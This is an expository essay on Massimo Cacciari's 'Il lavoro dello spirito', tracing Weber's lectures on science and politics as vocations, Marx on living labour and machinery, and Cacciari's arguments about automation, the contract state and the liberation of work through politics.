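# Massimo Cacciari's Il lavoro dello spirito: work, vocation and automation

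## The book and the Weber lectures it interprets

*Il lavoro dello spirito* (2020) is a short essay by the Italian philosopher Massimo Cacciari about two lectures that the German sociologist Max Weber gave near the end of his life, one on science and one on politics. Cacciari reads them as a reckoning with the hope, running from Kant and Goethe to Marx, that free intellectual work might become the model for all work. Born in Venice in 1944, Cacciari helped to found the journal *Contropiano* in 1968, sat in the Italian parliament from 1976 to 1983 and later became mayor of Venice. Seagull Books, his English-language publisher, lists him as a former Communist deputy and professor emeritus of aesthetics. His earlier work on Weber includes a discussion in *L'Arcipelago* (1997) and an edition of the two lectures, *Il lavoro intellettuale come professione* (Mondadori, 2018), to which he added an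 updated version of an essay he had already written on them.

Adelphi published the book in its Piccola Biblioteca series with the subtitle *Saggio su Max Weber* ("Essay on Max Weber"). It is short, and the closing quotation in Piazzese's (2021) review comes from page 94. Judging by the passages Piazzese cites, Cacciari begins with the place of science in modern thought, moves to the relation between capitalism and political authority, then discusses Thomas Mann and the German middle class, and ends with the weakness of present-day politics. Matteo Mandarini, who teaches politics and organisation at Queen Mary University of London, translated the book into English as *The Labour of Spirit* (2025). Seagull Books published the 130-page translation in its Italian List, first in India and from October 2025 elsewhere. In a June 2020 review, which IHU Unisinos (2020) published in Portuguese, Roberto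 Esposito connected the essay with that year's emergency, in which scientists and governments were disputing who should make the final decisions. Cacciari has discussed artificial intelligence mostly in later interviews and lectures.

### Two lectures for Munich students

Weber's lectures belonged to a series that students planned but never completed. Tribe (2018), in *Max Weber's "Science as a Vocation"*, traces the plan to a May 1917 article by Alexander Schwab, a member of the Free Student Movement, which claimed to represent students outside the traditional fraternities. Schwab attacked the *Beruf*, the profession to which the modern bourgeois gives his life, as an idol that had to fall. He wrote that the Greeks had treated economic activity as a means, while the modern West had turned it into an end. He saw particular harm among people who earn their living by intellectual work, such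 as artists, scholars, judges, officials and teachers. In his view, only Max Weber and his brother Alfred had said anything important about the problem.

The movement's Bavarian branch answered with a lecture series called "Geistige Arbeit als Beruf" ("Intellectual Work as a Vocation") and asked Weber to contribute. He gave "Science as a Vocation" on 7 November 1917, the day the Bolsheviks seized power in Petrograd, in the Steinickesaal, a small theatre and lecture room linked to a Munich bookshop. He gave "Politics as a Vocation" in the same room on 28 January 1919, after Germany's defeat and the fall of its monarchy. The organisers also wanted lectures on education and art, but apparently nobody delivered them, so Weber's two lectures made up the whole series. He revised both texts that winter, and the publisher released them as separate pamphlets on the same day in the summer of 1919.

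Cacciari's title translates the students' heading. *Geist* means both mind and spirit in German, so *geistige Arbeit* can be "intellectual work", as in the title of the 2018 edition, or "the labour of spirit", which sounds more Hegelian. Italian booksellers credit Weber with the heading and place the lectures at the University of Munich, but Tribe's reconstruction contradicts both claims. The misattribution of the heading matters for reading the book because the students had put their own question to Weber, whether work of the mind can remain free once it is also a livelihood.

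### Beruf, from religious duty to steel cage

The word *Beruf* means both a profession and a vocation. D'Andrea (2024) explains in *Lavoro e senso della vita in Max Weber* that, in its descriptive sense, the word covers any activity that a person pursues continuously and as a specialist, among others who specialise in other things. A *Beruf* need not be work, because Weber counts as work only effort that the agent intends, at least in part, as a means of obtaining useful goods or services. A person with a private income who lives entirely for politics therefore has a profession without working in this sense. This definition raises a difficulty, because if work is a means of getting further means, anyone who asks what a whole life of work is for has to look for the answer outside the work.

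Weber (1905), in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, traced the modern sense of *Beruf* ("calling" or "occupation") to Luther's translation of the Bible, where it first appears in the book of Jesus Sirach. Catholic teaching had set the monk's life above worldly occupations. Luther came to hold that a Christian lives acceptably to God only by carrying out the duties of his position in the world, which made doing an ordinary job the highest form of moral activity. His idea of a calling was still conservative, because he expected people to stay in the station where God had placed them.

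The Calvinists supplied the drive that Luther's doctrine lacked. They believed that God had settled from eternity who would be saved and that no sacrament, church or good deed could alter the decision. Believers desperately wanted to know their fate, but nobody could tell them. In D'Andrea's account of Weber, methodical work acquired its force because it could serve as a sign of salvation, even though it could not earn it. Profit could be a sign too, because the Puritan entrepreneur owed God the most efficient use of the resources in his charge, and profit indicated that he had done this duty. Labourers could also regard badly paid work as a task from God.

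In the eighteenth century the religious reasons weakened, but the conduct persisted. Weber's chief example is Benjamin Franklin, for whom virtue had become a means to profit, and profit a conscious goal. Utilitarians then justified business by its contribution to general happiness, while according to Adam Smith's theory of the harmony of interests, private gain would benefit the public anyway. D'Andrea stresses that this was a much weaker motive. If spending and leisure also benefit the public, there is no special reason for ascetic devotion to work, and contributing to general happiness does not unify a person's life.

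By Weber's own day the economy no longer needed the religious motive for work. In the revised text of his study, Weber (1920) wrote, "The Puritan wanted to work in a calling; we are forced to do so." Capitalism had at first needed labourers who would submit to it for conscience' sake, but once it was established and bound to machine production, it could make people work whatever they believed, and might go on doing so until the last ton of fossil coal had burned. The Puritan preacher Richard Baxter had wanted care for external goods to lie on the saint's shoulders like a light cloak. Weber wrote that the cloak had become a steel cage (the "iron cage" of the older English translation), by which he meant an economic order that compels people to work in its way.

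On D'Andrea's reading, the consequences for the meaning of work are bleak. Entrepreneurs lost their justification for two reasons. People came to recognise many competing values, of which the greatest happiness is only one, and the class conflict of late capitalism made the harmony of interests hard to believe in. Entrepreneurs were left with the pleasure of winning, and Weber observed that in the United States the pursuit of profit was becoming a kind of sport. Workers lost the promise of eternal reward that had made their lot tolerable. They now experienced factory labour as a meaningless necessity and defended themselves against it, often by deliberately working slowly, even where there was no union.

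D'Andrea finds that Weber left one possibility open, that a socialist upbringing might do for work what religion had done. In 1907 Weber studied output at his family's weaving mill in Oerlinghausen. The outstanding workers included women from Pietist homes, as his theory would predict, but also the most unionised men, which the theory would not explain. He was inclined to think that capable workers joined unions, rather than that socialism made workers capable, but he called for careful research into the question. The evidence was slender, since it came from one mill, and Weber treated it as such. A socialist upbringing would in any case restore only a sense of duty. According to D'Andrea, Weber thought the material conditions of modern factory work ruled out revaluing it as a chance for creativity or self-realisation.

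### Science as a vocation

Weber (1919) began *Science as a Vocation* with reasons to doubt that scientists and politicians had escaped this fate, although they can still care about their work for its own sake. A young German scholar received only students' fees for lecturing, and needed private money to live on while waiting for a chair that might never come. The large German institutes of medicine and natural science were already moving towards the alternative, the American system of paid assistants. Weber called these institutes "state capitalist" enterprises, in which assistants depend on state-owned equipment, and hence on the director, just as factory hands depend on the management. Marx's account of workers separated from the means of production now applied to the laboratory, and Weber expected the same separation in disciplines where scholars still owned their tools, chiefly their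 libraries.

The inner side of the vocation had changed too. Science had entered a phase of specialisation that Weber thought would never end, and only a strict specialist could hope to achieve something lasting. Such a specialist must be able to put on blinkers and feel that the fate of his soul depends on getting one conjecture right at one place in one manuscript. Passion is necessary but cannot force a result. Ideas come unpredictably, usually after long work at a desk but often away from it, and Weber thought it childish to suppose that a mathematician gets anywhere with only a ruler and calculating machines. He thought business needed imagination too, and that an industrialist without it would have done better to remain a clerk.

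A painting that succeeds on its own terms never becomes obsolete, but a scientist knows that others will overtake even his lasting achievements in ten, twenty or fifty years, and he has to want them to. Weber therefore asks why anyone should devote a life to something that never comes to an end. Technical usefulness explains why other people pay for science, but not why the scientist should find it worth doing for its own sake.

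Earlier thinkers had answers to the question of what science is for. Plato took the concept to be the way to true being, Leonardo and the Renaissance experimenters sought the way to true art and true nature, and the naturalist Jan Swammerdam offered proof of God's providence in the anatomy of a louse. Weber considered all of these hopes dead, along with the belief that science leads to happiness. He called the process that ended them disenchantment, the growing belief that no mysterious forces are at work which calculation could not in principle master. This belief does not require people to know more about their surroundings. A streetcar passenger generally has no idea what makes it move, but believes he could find out. In such a world, there is no longer a purpose for knowledge to reveal. Weber took from Tolstoy the conclusion that science does not answer the one question that matters,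 what we should do and how we should live.

Weber supported the point with examples from different disciplines. Medical science shows how to preserve life, but not whether a given life is worth living to the person who has it. Jurisprudence establishes what the rules imply, but not whether there should be law. Every science presupposes that its results are worth knowing, and none can prove it. Weber added a second, much larger thesis that ultimate values stand in irreconcilable conflict, like the gods of an ancient city, so each person has to choose which to serve.

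Weber's claim that a science cannot establish the worth of its own enterprise is very plausible, given what its methods are. His claim that values are permanently at war is less secure, because he supports it mostly with examples, such as the rival merits of French and German culture or the clash between the Sermon on the Mount and worldly dignity. One could accept that physics gives no guidance on how to live and still hold that people can sometimes reason their way to agreement about ends.

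Weber still thought science had a practical use. It provides techniques and trains people in methods of thinking. It can also give clarity. A teacher can show students which means a given end requires, what side effects to expect, and which ultimate commitments their position implies, but the students must choose the end themselves.

### Politics as a vocation

By January 1919 students in Munich were looking for leaders. Weber had been reluctant to speak and had proposed the liberal politician Friedrich Naumann in his place. According to Tribe, the organiser may have changed Weber's mind by mentioning that radical students wanted Kurt Eisner, the socialist head of Bavaria's revolutionary government, whom Weber regarded as a man of conviction with no sense of consequences.

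*Politics as a Vocation* (Weber, 1919), like the lecture before it, discusses outward conditions first and then the inner calling. Weber defined the state by its means, as the community that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. Politics is then the effort to share in that power or influence its distribution. Modern officials do not own the buildings, money or weapons they use, and Weber again compared them to workers who do not own their tools. He also distinguished living "for" politics from living "off" it, though most politicians in practice do both. The difference is economic, since someone who takes no income from politics needs another source.

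For Weber, a politician with a true calling needs passion for a cause, a feeling of responsibility and a sense of proportion. He explains how these fit together by distinguishing two ethics. A person who follows the ethic of conviction (*Gesinnungsethik*, "ethic of ultimate ends" in the standard translation) does what is right and leaves the outcome to God. A person who follows the ethic of responsibility (*Verantwortungsethik*) answers for the foreseeable results of an action, including those caused by other people's ordinary failings. Weber's example of the ethic of conviction is a syndicalist, a revolutionary trade unionist, who is unmoved when shown that his action will strengthen reaction and deepen the oppression of his class. If harm follows, he blames the world or the stupidity of others, because he believes his duty was to keep the flame of protest alight.

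Weber objects to the pure ethic of conviction because politics relies on force as its decisive means. Political actors must therefore sometimes use dangerous or morally dubious means to reach good ends. Anyone who followed the ethic of conviction consistently would have to renounce all such means, but Weber saw preachers of love suddenly call for one last act of violence to abolish violence. The ethic of responsibility does not remove the difficulty, since Weber held that no ethic can determine when a good end justifies bad means or how bad those means may be.

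He called the two maxims irreconcilably opposed and then, near the end of the lecture, said that they complete each other. Both statements can be true if the maxims conflict as principles but one person can combine them. No formula determines which ethic a politician should apply, but a mature politician may weigh consequences with full seriousness and still reach a point at which he says, with Luther, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Only someone capable of both has the calling for politics. Such a politician also needs a clear view of means and their probable effects. Weber had allowed that science could provide this, but he left the choice of cause to faith.

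## Intellectual work as the model of free work, and how the economy absorbs it

Cacciari sets Weber's sober picture of the scientist and the politician against the older hope for free intellectual work. He argues that philosophers from Kant to Marx came to demand the liberation of all labour because they described intellectual work as creative and autonomous. Science then became the leading form of intellectual work and the main source of productivity, so capital had to appropriate it. Intellectual work, once the model of free work, became another kind of commanded labour, in which someone else decides what the work is for and how it is done.

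### From free thought to free labour

For the German idealists, thinking was already a kind of labour. Fichte held that reason must bring under its own rule everything that confronts it as "not-I", meaning whatever the thinking subject finds already there. In the study of nature this task leads to science, and in law and politics it leads people to reject any authority that blocks the free use of reason. Hegel saw the labourer as collective and defined spirit as the activity of each and all, a phrase that the jurist Francesco Perrone (2021) quotes in *Il lavoro dello spirito dopo Max Weber*. Roberto Esposito, in the review that IHU Unisinos translated, connects even the idea of revolution with this tradition. People who believe that the human spirit has only the limits it sets itself will want to free it from the constraints of capitalist organisation.

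Marx gave the idea a more concrete form in the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857 and 1858. The World Socialist Movement's *Labour under socialism* quotes his reply to Adam Smith, who had treated labour as a sacrifice of rest. Marx agreed that slave, serf and wage labour had always been repulsive, but he blamed this on compulsion. He considered overcoming obstacles liberating in itself. His example of "really free working" was composing music. He called it "the most intense exertion", rejecting Charles Fourier's belief that attractive work would be mere amusement. A composer's work is difficult and constrained, but the composer decides what it is for and how to do it.

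On page 13 of the book, in a passage Piazzese quotes at length, Cacciari extends his argument from intellectual work to all work. Philosophical work, completed in modern science, is incompatible with any judge above it, and so it becomes the model for the whole age. Its form therefore "imposes the revolutionary path" to the liberation of all labour. This inference holds only if intellectual work is free because of its form, not its subject matter. If philosophers may refuse orders because they are reasoning beings, then weavers, who also reason, can ask why they have to follow orders.

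Cacciari calls the activity at the centre of this model *scientiam facere*, the making of science, by which he means research as people carry it out, not the stock of results in a library. On page 31 he writes that scientific and political work are both intellectual work, and that together they are the "hegemonic" form of work in modern times. The claim makes sense if it means that other work has come to depend on theirs, not that they employ the most people. This dependence is easy to see for science. Scientists have their own reasons to seek a place in the productive system, because since Bacon and Descartes they have expected their knowledge to have technical uses, and their research needs expensive equipment.

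Once productivity depends on science, no firm can leave science outside its control. Perrone summarises Cacciari as arguing that the capitalist system tends by its nature to take in every kind of work, manual or intellectual, and reduce it to a technique that serves profit. Weber's laboratory assistants were an early case. Cacciari sees a contradiction here, because scientific work can show its creativity only if its autonomy is guaranteed (p. 21). An employer that dictates what researchers may look for risks losing the creativity it hired them for.

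### Marx on living labour and machines

The claim that capital has to appropriate science comes from Marx's theory of value. Marx distinguished living labour, the activity of people at work, from the past labour stored in tools, buildings and machines. In his theory, a machine passes on to the product only the value it already has. Living labour adds new value, which Marx measured by the time the work normally takes. Workers add more value than they receive in wages, and the difference is the source of profit. On page 16, Cacciari emphasises the unlimited productivity Marx attributed to living labour and concludes that the energy behind it is not material. This brings Marx close to Hegel, because it makes even factory labour a form of the labour of spirit.

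Marx considered what machinery does to living labour in a section of the *Grundrisse* often called the "fragment on machines". A craftsman's tool is useless without his skill, but the machine in an automatic factory "is itself the virtuoso", and its movement regulates what the worker does (reprinted in MR Online, 2019). The science behind the machine is absent from the worker's mind and acts on him "as an alien power". In *The Chapter on Capital (continuation)*, the part of the notebooks containing this section, Marx wrote that capital is fully developed only when the means of labour has taken this form. Pasquinelli (2019) traces the idea to the utopian socialist William Thompson, who argued in 1824 that knowledge could become a power hostile to workers once machines had alienated it from them.

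The passage then becomes more hopeful. As production comes to rest on the general state of science, the worker steps aside from the process and becomes its "watchman and regulator". Output depends less and less on the hours he works. Marx (1973) wrote in the *Grundrisse* that when direct labour is no longer the great source of wealth, "labour time ceases and must cease to be its measure". Wolfgang Fritz Haug's *General Intellect* (2024), a Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung dictionary entry on Marx's phrase for this shared knowledge, describes the resulting contradiction. Capital reduces the labour time in each product to a minimum, yet still treats labour time as the only measure and source of wealth. Marx expected this way of regulating production to break down. People could then use the time saved for their own development, and they would return to production as different people, with society's accumulated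 knowledge in their heads.

Scholars disagree about how much weight to give these pages. Marx used the phrase "general intellect" only once. Haug points out that much of the analysis describes English factories of the time. He adds that Marx had no conception of computers, although a worker who only watches and regulates would need control technology that did not yet exist. From 1990, Italian theorists such as Paolo Virno and Antonio Negri treated the passage as a description of the present, in which knowledge workers already embody the main productive force. Haug objects that firms still own much of this knowledge and restrict access to it. Spence doubts that general intellect is the main theme. He reads the passage as chiefly about fixed capital (plant and machinery), and thinks its narrow treatment of labour and value does not fit the rest of Marx's thought.

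In *Intervista a Massimo Cacciari* (2021), an interview by the labour lawyer Adalberto Perulli, Cacciari called the measurement of wealth by labour time the *caput mortuum* of Marx's theory, the alchemists' term for worthless residue. He kept Marx's idea that capitalism depends on taking over the productivity of living labour, and he said that living labour today takes the form of *scientiam facere*, the making of science. In Marx's passage, by contrast, workers mostly confront science in the form of the machine. The two views are compatible if one separates research from its results. A chemist doing research performs living labour, and the patented process that the chemist's employer ends up owning is past labour in Marx's sense.

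Marx could define exploitation as the hours people work beyond those that cover their wages. Cacciari gives up that measure, so he needs another way to show that capital takes something others have produced. In the interview, he relies on a claim about who produces science.

### Who made the wealth?

Suppose a plant automates and goes from 100 workers to 5, while its output, its prices and the pay of each remaining worker stay the same. These figures and those below are invented.

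| Per year | With 100 workers | With 5 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Units produced | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| Hours worked | 160,000 | 8,000 |
| Sales | €10 million | €10 million |
| Materials | €4 million | €4 million |
| Machinery and software | €0.4 million | €2 million |
| Wages | €5 million | €0.25 million |
| Remainder | €0.6 million | €3.75 million |

After paying for materials and machinery, the plant used to have €35 left for every hour of work, and it now has €500. The five workers are not working fourteen times as hard, so their hours do not explain the change. The owner put up the money and took the risk, and can reasonably claim a return for both. But the table has already deducted the cost of the machines, and it does not show that the whole €3.75 million is a fair return. The purchase price of the machines covered the pay of the engineers who designed them, but included nothing for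 the mathematics and physics those engineers had learned or for the teachers who taught them.

Answering Perulli on this last contribution, Cacciari said that science is essentially a social process, even more than the old commanded labour of manufacturing was. Its productivity depends on a society's general culture, how it organises education and how well its different specialists work together. The resulting wealth comes from all this or, in Marx's terms, from the labour time a whole society has spent preparing the ground for science. He concluded that the whole society should be able to draw its well-being from this wealth.

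This is convincing as an account of causes. No firm could build the machines in the example from nothing, and most of the knowledge in them is older than the firm. It is harder to move from that account to a claim on the wealth. Schools and universities also helped form the plant's competitors, which did not automate, so the common inheritance cannot by itself explain why this plant did. And even if society made most of the €3.75 million possible, Cacciari needs a further principle to show that contributing to wealth gives a right to share in it, and how large the share should be. He states the conclusion without supplying that principle.

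The remainder may also be temporary. In Marx's theory, the plant earns its extra profit only while its competitors still need 100 workers. Once they have all automated, competition lowers the price and much of the gain passes to the buyers. The plant still makes 160,000 units in one-twentieth of the hours, whoever receives the money, and this is the gap between wealth and labour time that Marx had in mind. If the original 100 workers divided the remaining hours equally, each would work 80 hours a year. Under ordinary employment contracts, five of them would have full-time jobs and the other 95 would have no work.

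### What the book says about automation

Nothing in the published accounts of *Il lavoro dello spirito* suggests that Cacciari discusses a case like this one. Piazzese, Esposito and Perrone all describe the book's argument about labour, but none mentions machines replacing workers or people losing their jobs. This evidence is indirect, but three reviewers, one of them a jurist writing about work, would probably have mentioned a thesis about unemployment.

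In the publisher's description of Cacciari's English edition, the labour of spirit dissolves into a "universal machinism" that absorbs science. The bookseller Libreria Coletti uses the same phrase in Italian, *universale macchinismo*. In both texts it appears beside "the capitalist form of production" and seems to mean that whole system, not only factory equipment. Cacciari objects that the system advances toward no end. On page 94 he describes the dominance of an unlimited, measureless becoming, which the labour of spirit can interrupt because it involves considering time in the light of ends.

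On pages 25 and 26, Cacciari writes that no invisible hand will bring science, technology and the putting to work of masses of dependent labour into harmony. He is describing an economy in which large numbers of people still work under orders. He also asks whether wage labour, which separates workers from their product, can last indefinitely as production comes to rely less on physical work and more on intellectual work. That question is about the kind of work people do, and it would arise even if the number of jobs never fell. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the 2020 book as a forecast of technological unemployment.

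### Could all work be free?

A few free scholars show that free work is possible, but not that everyone could have it at once, because their freedom may depend on the commanded labour of others who grow the food and heat the library. Just after the sentence on labour time, Marx wrote that "the non-labour of the few" had until then been a condition for developing the powers of the human mind, and that it would cease to be one when wealth no longer required the surplus labour of the many. He relied on machinery to extend to everyone what only a minority had enjoyed. Cacciari needs a similar premise, but in the accounts of his book machinery appears only as part of the system that absorbs free work.

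Even with enough machines, some jobs would still fit the model badly. A composer can put a score away until the next day, but a night nurse has to turn a patient at three in the morning. The nurse may have wide discretion over how to give care and may believe in it completely, but does not choose the task as a composer chooses a piece. Much necessary work will never be free if free work means work whose purpose one sets oneself, but far more of it could be if one only has to understand and accept the purpose. Weber, as D'Andrea reads him, would have doubted that factory work could be free even in this second sense.

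The argument is stronger as a demand that work be free than as a prediction that it will be. The description of the English edition calls the labour of spirit a "regulative idea", Kant's term for an aim that guides people even if they can never fully reach it. On this reading, the free scholar's work is a standard for judging other work, and anyone who organises work under command has to explain why it could not be organised otherwise, though sometimes they will have a good explanation.

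Perrone accepts the demand and asks what gives it authority. A political community may declare that it must guarantee the freedom of work, but in his view the declaration is only a *flatus vocis*, an empty sound, unless freedom belongs to the objective order of reality. Otherwise economic and technical powers will override it to use labour for their own purposes. He illustrates the problem with judges, who have to balance the employer's freedom of enterprise, which article 41 of the Italian constitution protects, against social rights. Perrone argues that the purpose of a particular statute will not settle whether they should divide resources between a firm and its workers according to merit or need, because the answer depends on the kind of social justice the community wants to achieve. Anyone who had to divide the remainder in the example would face the same difficulty.

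Perrone also finds a problem in the book itself. Cacciari takes science as the model for liberating labour, but on pages 37 and 38 he denies that scientific activity as such has anything to do with ideas of salvation, freedom or happiness. The two claims are consistent if science is free in the way people practise it, with no outside judge of its results, but does not investigate or promote freedom. A society could then have free laboratories and use their results to run its factories more strictly. Perrone concludes that political work has to direct science towards the freedom of the person. He adds that Cacciari does not explain how free work could become productive within the economy and remain free.

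For the objective basis, Perrone draws on Plato and on Christian thought, in which reason is by nature dialogue between persons, so that one person's freedom includes a relation to others from the start. He notes that this agrees with John Paul II's encyclical *Laborem exercens*, which gave labour priority over capital. He shows why a jurist would want such a basis, since the balancing of rights can look arbitrary without one. But he does not show that it exists, and someone who shares Weber's view that ultimate values conflict will not grant it. Perrone believes that Cacciari has identified the ordering principle he is looking for, but Cacciari's own words give him limited support. Eight months before Perrone's essay appeared, Cacciari had told Perulli that justice is a function within positive law, not an order above it, and that without this function law loses its authority and becomes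 merely the power of whoever holds it at the time.

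## Why Cacciari leaves the liberation of work to politics

Science can reduce the hours a job takes, but it cannot determine how people should use the hours saved. The machines in the invented plant run equally well whether 100 people share the remaining hours or five people work full time, so somebody has to choose on other grounds. Cacciari agrees with Weber that science supplies means but does not set ends. He therefore looks to politics to liberate work, although he believes that politics has lost much of the power it would need.

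### The promise science could not keep

Cacciari traced the hope that science would free work in a lecture on utopia for the Filosofarti festival on 22 February 2021. VareseNews' *Occidente senza utopie* (2021) reports that he began with the imaginary states of Thomas More, Tommaso Campanella and Francis Bacon, which are governed by knowledge. In Bacon's *New Atlantis*, science and the state are the same. By the nineteenth century, people had come to believe that science could free them from all "animal toil". Cacciari said that this utopia both came true and failed, because technical progress did transform production but took the form of capitalism, which exploited workers even more than before.

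The utopia was meant to end the exploitation of labour as *pena*, a word that means both punishment and suffering. Cacciari said that science could not do this, because it cannot guarantee happiness of any kind. Ending such labour would take "an extraordinary political action".

Working hours in industrial countries have fallen a great deal since the nineteenth century. Machines made this possible, but employers seldom shortened the day just because they could, and unions and factory laws brought about much of the reduction. This supports Cacciari's claim that liberation needs politics, though it was mostly ordinary politics, conducted through strikes and legislation.

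Cacciari describes a second, more drastic utopia, which Ernst Bloch, Walter Benjamin and Georg Lukács developed in the early twentieth century when they gave Marxism a messianic form. Bacon's heirs had expected progress to continue the course of history, but these thinkers wanted a revolution that would break it. Cacciari says their utopia was short-lived and the West now has neither utopia. In his account, Western science is fully disenchanted, and Western history keeps moving without progressing towards anything.

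### Politics as intellectual work

In *Il lavoro dello spirito*, Cacciari calls the activity that sets collective ends "the Political" (*il Politico*), to distinguish it from the parties and offices of the day. He writes on page 21 that the system needs a Political "immanent" to it, working from within. Politicians may dispute the primacy of the economy, but they cannot stand outside it and give orders. A year before the book came out, he had told Francesco Bellusci, in *L'ultimo eroe. Conversazione con Massimo Cacciari* (2019), that "politics in command" was as utopian as an autonomous science. He wanted politicians who could contradict economic powers and bargain with them as equals.

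Hernando (2021), in *Massimo Cacciari, Il lavoro dello spirito*, explains that Cacciari reads Weber's second lecture as a warning to future politicians that without intellectual strength they will be powerless, merely administering an economy to which they are subject. Weber's ethic of responsibility requires them to propose ends that a realistic analysis shows to be possible. Cacciari attributes to Weber the project of a political class that is free of rhetoric and ideology and has the sense of duty already found in professional work (p. 66). He contrasts this with Thomas Mann's *Reflections of a Nonpolitical Man* (1918), which attacked politics as an accomplice of democratisation. Cacciari asks why democratisation must bring the spiritual poverty of mass movements (p. 70).

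He thinks representative institutions can prevent this if they select capable people. On page 88 he describes representation as a compromise between the *maior pars* and the *sanior pars*, the larger and the sounder part of a community. He considers direct democracy an ideal at best and a legend at worst. Parties, unions and associations therefore matter to him, as they stand between society and government and train people for office. Cacciari writes on page 89 that when politics loses real power, demagogy grows inside its institutions. An "incompetent multitude" then enters politics and gives its resentments a varnish of political identity (p. 90). If he is right, the decline reinforces itself, because incompetent politicians will lose still more power.

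Competence is not enough for Cacciari's purposes, however. If Weber is right that no science can establish ultimate ends, politicians can be experts on means and consequences, but nobody can be an expert on what a society should want. The sounder part of an assembly may know better than the rest how to finance a shorter working week, but it has no special authority on whether to have one.

On pages 92 and 93, Cacciari writes that if politics is ever to be autonomous under global capitalism, it will have to rest on the "self-liberating power of intellectual labour". This power would both drive politics and be its goal. But in his own account, scientific work is creative only if somebody guarantees its autonomy. Politics is the obvious guarantor, so politics and intellectual work would each need the other to be strong already.

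### Who decides in an emergency?

The book appeared in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, when politics plainly depended on science. Roberto Esposito, in a review translated by IHU Unisinos, asked whether scientific knowledge or political power makes the final decision in a state of exception. Following Weber and Cacciari, he answers that neither can make it alone. Scientists have to leave ultimate values aside, though their work rests on principles that science has not proved. The decision has to remain with politicians, who need technical help to reach it. An epidemiologist can estimate how many infections closing the schools would prevent, but a minister has to decide how many lost school days a prevented death is worth, and can only guess without the estimate. Esposito concludes that modern democracy depends on holding science and value together without expecting to merge them.

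Three days after Esposito's review, on the centenary of Weber's death, Bellusci (2020), in *Max Weber*, was more willing than Esposito to say how experts and politicians should cooperate. He rejected the "decisionist" model, which he derived from Weber, in which experts advise and politicians decide. He also rejected the technocratic model, in which politicians only fill the gaps in an expert analysis, because it treats social problems as technical ones. He preferred a "pragmatic" model in which expert findings can change people's values and values can redirect research, with public discussion connecting them. This model better describes how a democracy might make a long decision, such as one about the climate. It helps less when a government has to act within days, as in the decisions Esposito was asking about.

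### A state that guards contracts

Cacciari does not think the modern state is holding science and value together. He says it has stopped trying to direct the economy and has become the guardian of capitalist production, with only contracts left to guarantee. Cacciari writes, in a sentence Perulli calls "truly terrible", that the state under the rule of law "considers above itself the pure form of the contract". Justice then means only that people keep their agreements. According to Perrone, Cacciari calls what is left of political work an "anticyclical technique", which presumably means smoothing out booms and slumps. The publisher's description of the English edition says that political authority rests on a "promise of liberation". A state that has given up this promise therefore loses legitimacy as well as influence.

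Perulli objected that this gets the law wrong. Even for Hans Kelsen, the leading theorist of legal positivism, a contract binds only because the state recognises it, and higher sources of law shape its form and content. An Italian employee who signs away all paid holiday still has the right to it, because the constitution does not let anyone waive it. Perulli also denied that the law reduces justice to keeping agreements. Economic theories of law defend "efficient breach", in which a party breaks a contract and pays compensation because this costs less than performing it. Perulli suggested that contracts may instead be taking over tasks that once belonged to public law.

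Cacciari conceded that this part of the book was "too abbreviated" and that Perulli had rightly pointed out its limits and contradictions. He then defended a different claim, that the decisive players in global business and finance increasingly make their own rules for their constant dealings with one another, and that they press states to go along with them on taxes, trade and labour.

The new claim is about power, so Kelsen's hierarchy of laws does not refute it. A parliament may have the legal right to tax a company and still hold back because the company could leave. But Cacciari offered no evidence on how often this happens, and said only that the general tendency seemed to him beyond doubt. Perulli had also asked whether Europe still offered a workable social model, and whether labour clauses in trade agreements could help control global markets. Cacciari answered neither directly,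 and left the practical question to jurists, political scientists and economists.

### Empire

Cacciari thinks the contract state cannot last because capitalism needs more than contracts. On pages 25 and 26 he argues that conflicts among science, technology and the masses of dependent workers will check economic power unless a political authority manages them. Hernando gives migration, climate change and pandemics as examples of the crises that follow when such authority is missing. Contemporary capitalism is also divided into competing areas, and in this competition it "needs Empire".

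Cacciari derives "imperial" from the Latin *imperare*, to command. For him it combines effective command in the present with a promise about where the command is leading. He expects conflict among several "imperial spaces" rather than a single world state. He writes that politics does not belong to capitalism's past and may even be its future, though only in imperial form. He told Perulli that the imperial dimension inevitably conflicts with economic rationality. For example, a government may forbid a company to sell to a rival power even when buyer and seller both want the deal.

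Empire could restore the power of politics without freeing anyone's work. A government strong enough to command its largest companies might use them to win a war or a technological race, and might demand longer hours to do it. Cacciari's definition includes a promise, but not necessarily one of free labour.

Cacciari doubts that the state is the right instrument. On page 83 he asks whether politics can oppose capitalism within the limits of state sovereignty, as Weber assumed, or whether it needs "a Political beyond the State". He finds no answer in Weber. Hernando thinks he wants a Europe-wide programme. On Esposito's account, a return to national sovereignty is no alternative, because "sovereignism" is a mask for economic globalism. Cacciari made a similar point in an October 2020 talk on the book, according to La Piazza Rimini's *Cacciari con “Il lavoro dello spirito” alla riscoperta di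 una nuova Politica*. He said that for finance capitalism the state is an obstacle and the politician an ornament, and that sovereignism may help it to contain opposition. This suggestion about whom nationalist politics serves would need evidence from particular governments.

Piazzese raises a more basic objection by asking whether politics is in crisis at all, since its present form may be the only one compatible with capitalism. Its weakness would then be a normal result of the system, and only a different model of development could remedy it.

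Cacciari's book offers the beginnings of a reply to Piazzese. He admits on page 81 that intellectual and political forces are clearly developing in the direction Weber feared. But he adds that "it is by no means written" that things must end this way, and warns readers against being charmed by the pathos of pessimism. Piazzese's remedy, a new model of development, also needs politics, because somebody would have to introduce it. Piazzese ends close to Cacciari, hoping for politicians who can deal with economic powers on equal terms. His objection still counts against the idea that better-trained politicians would be enough, since the system might go on selecting those who give it the least trouble.

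### Welfare, remote work and organisation

Cacciari came closest to practical proposals in the February 2021 interview. He told Perulli that a whole society produces the wealth that comes from science, and that employment and distribution policies should start from this fact and lead to "a new idea of Welfare". Welfare states usually pay people because they have contributed or are in need, whereas Cacciari's premise suggests that everyone is owed a share. He did not say whether the share should take the form of money, public services or shorter hours, or who should pay for it.

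Perulli then asked whether remote work, platform work and new kinds of self-employment offered any hope of freedom. Cacciari answered that the enthusiasm for them was ideological. It hid the fact that these workers were still dependent and subject to orders sometimes "even more violent" than those of the old factory, and their apparent independence encouraged the harshest self-exploitation. Workers can hardly dispute these orders, since they come from nobody in particular. A courier whose app sends fewer deliveries, for example, may not know whom to ask, whereas a machinist could argue with a foreman.

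The description fits the courier better than a salaried employee who works from home two days a week and has a contract, a pension and a manager to call. Cacciari treated the two together and cited no studies of either. He was more convincing when he said that formal independence does not by itself improve a worker's social and political position, since choosing when to log in does not let a worker decide what the work is for.

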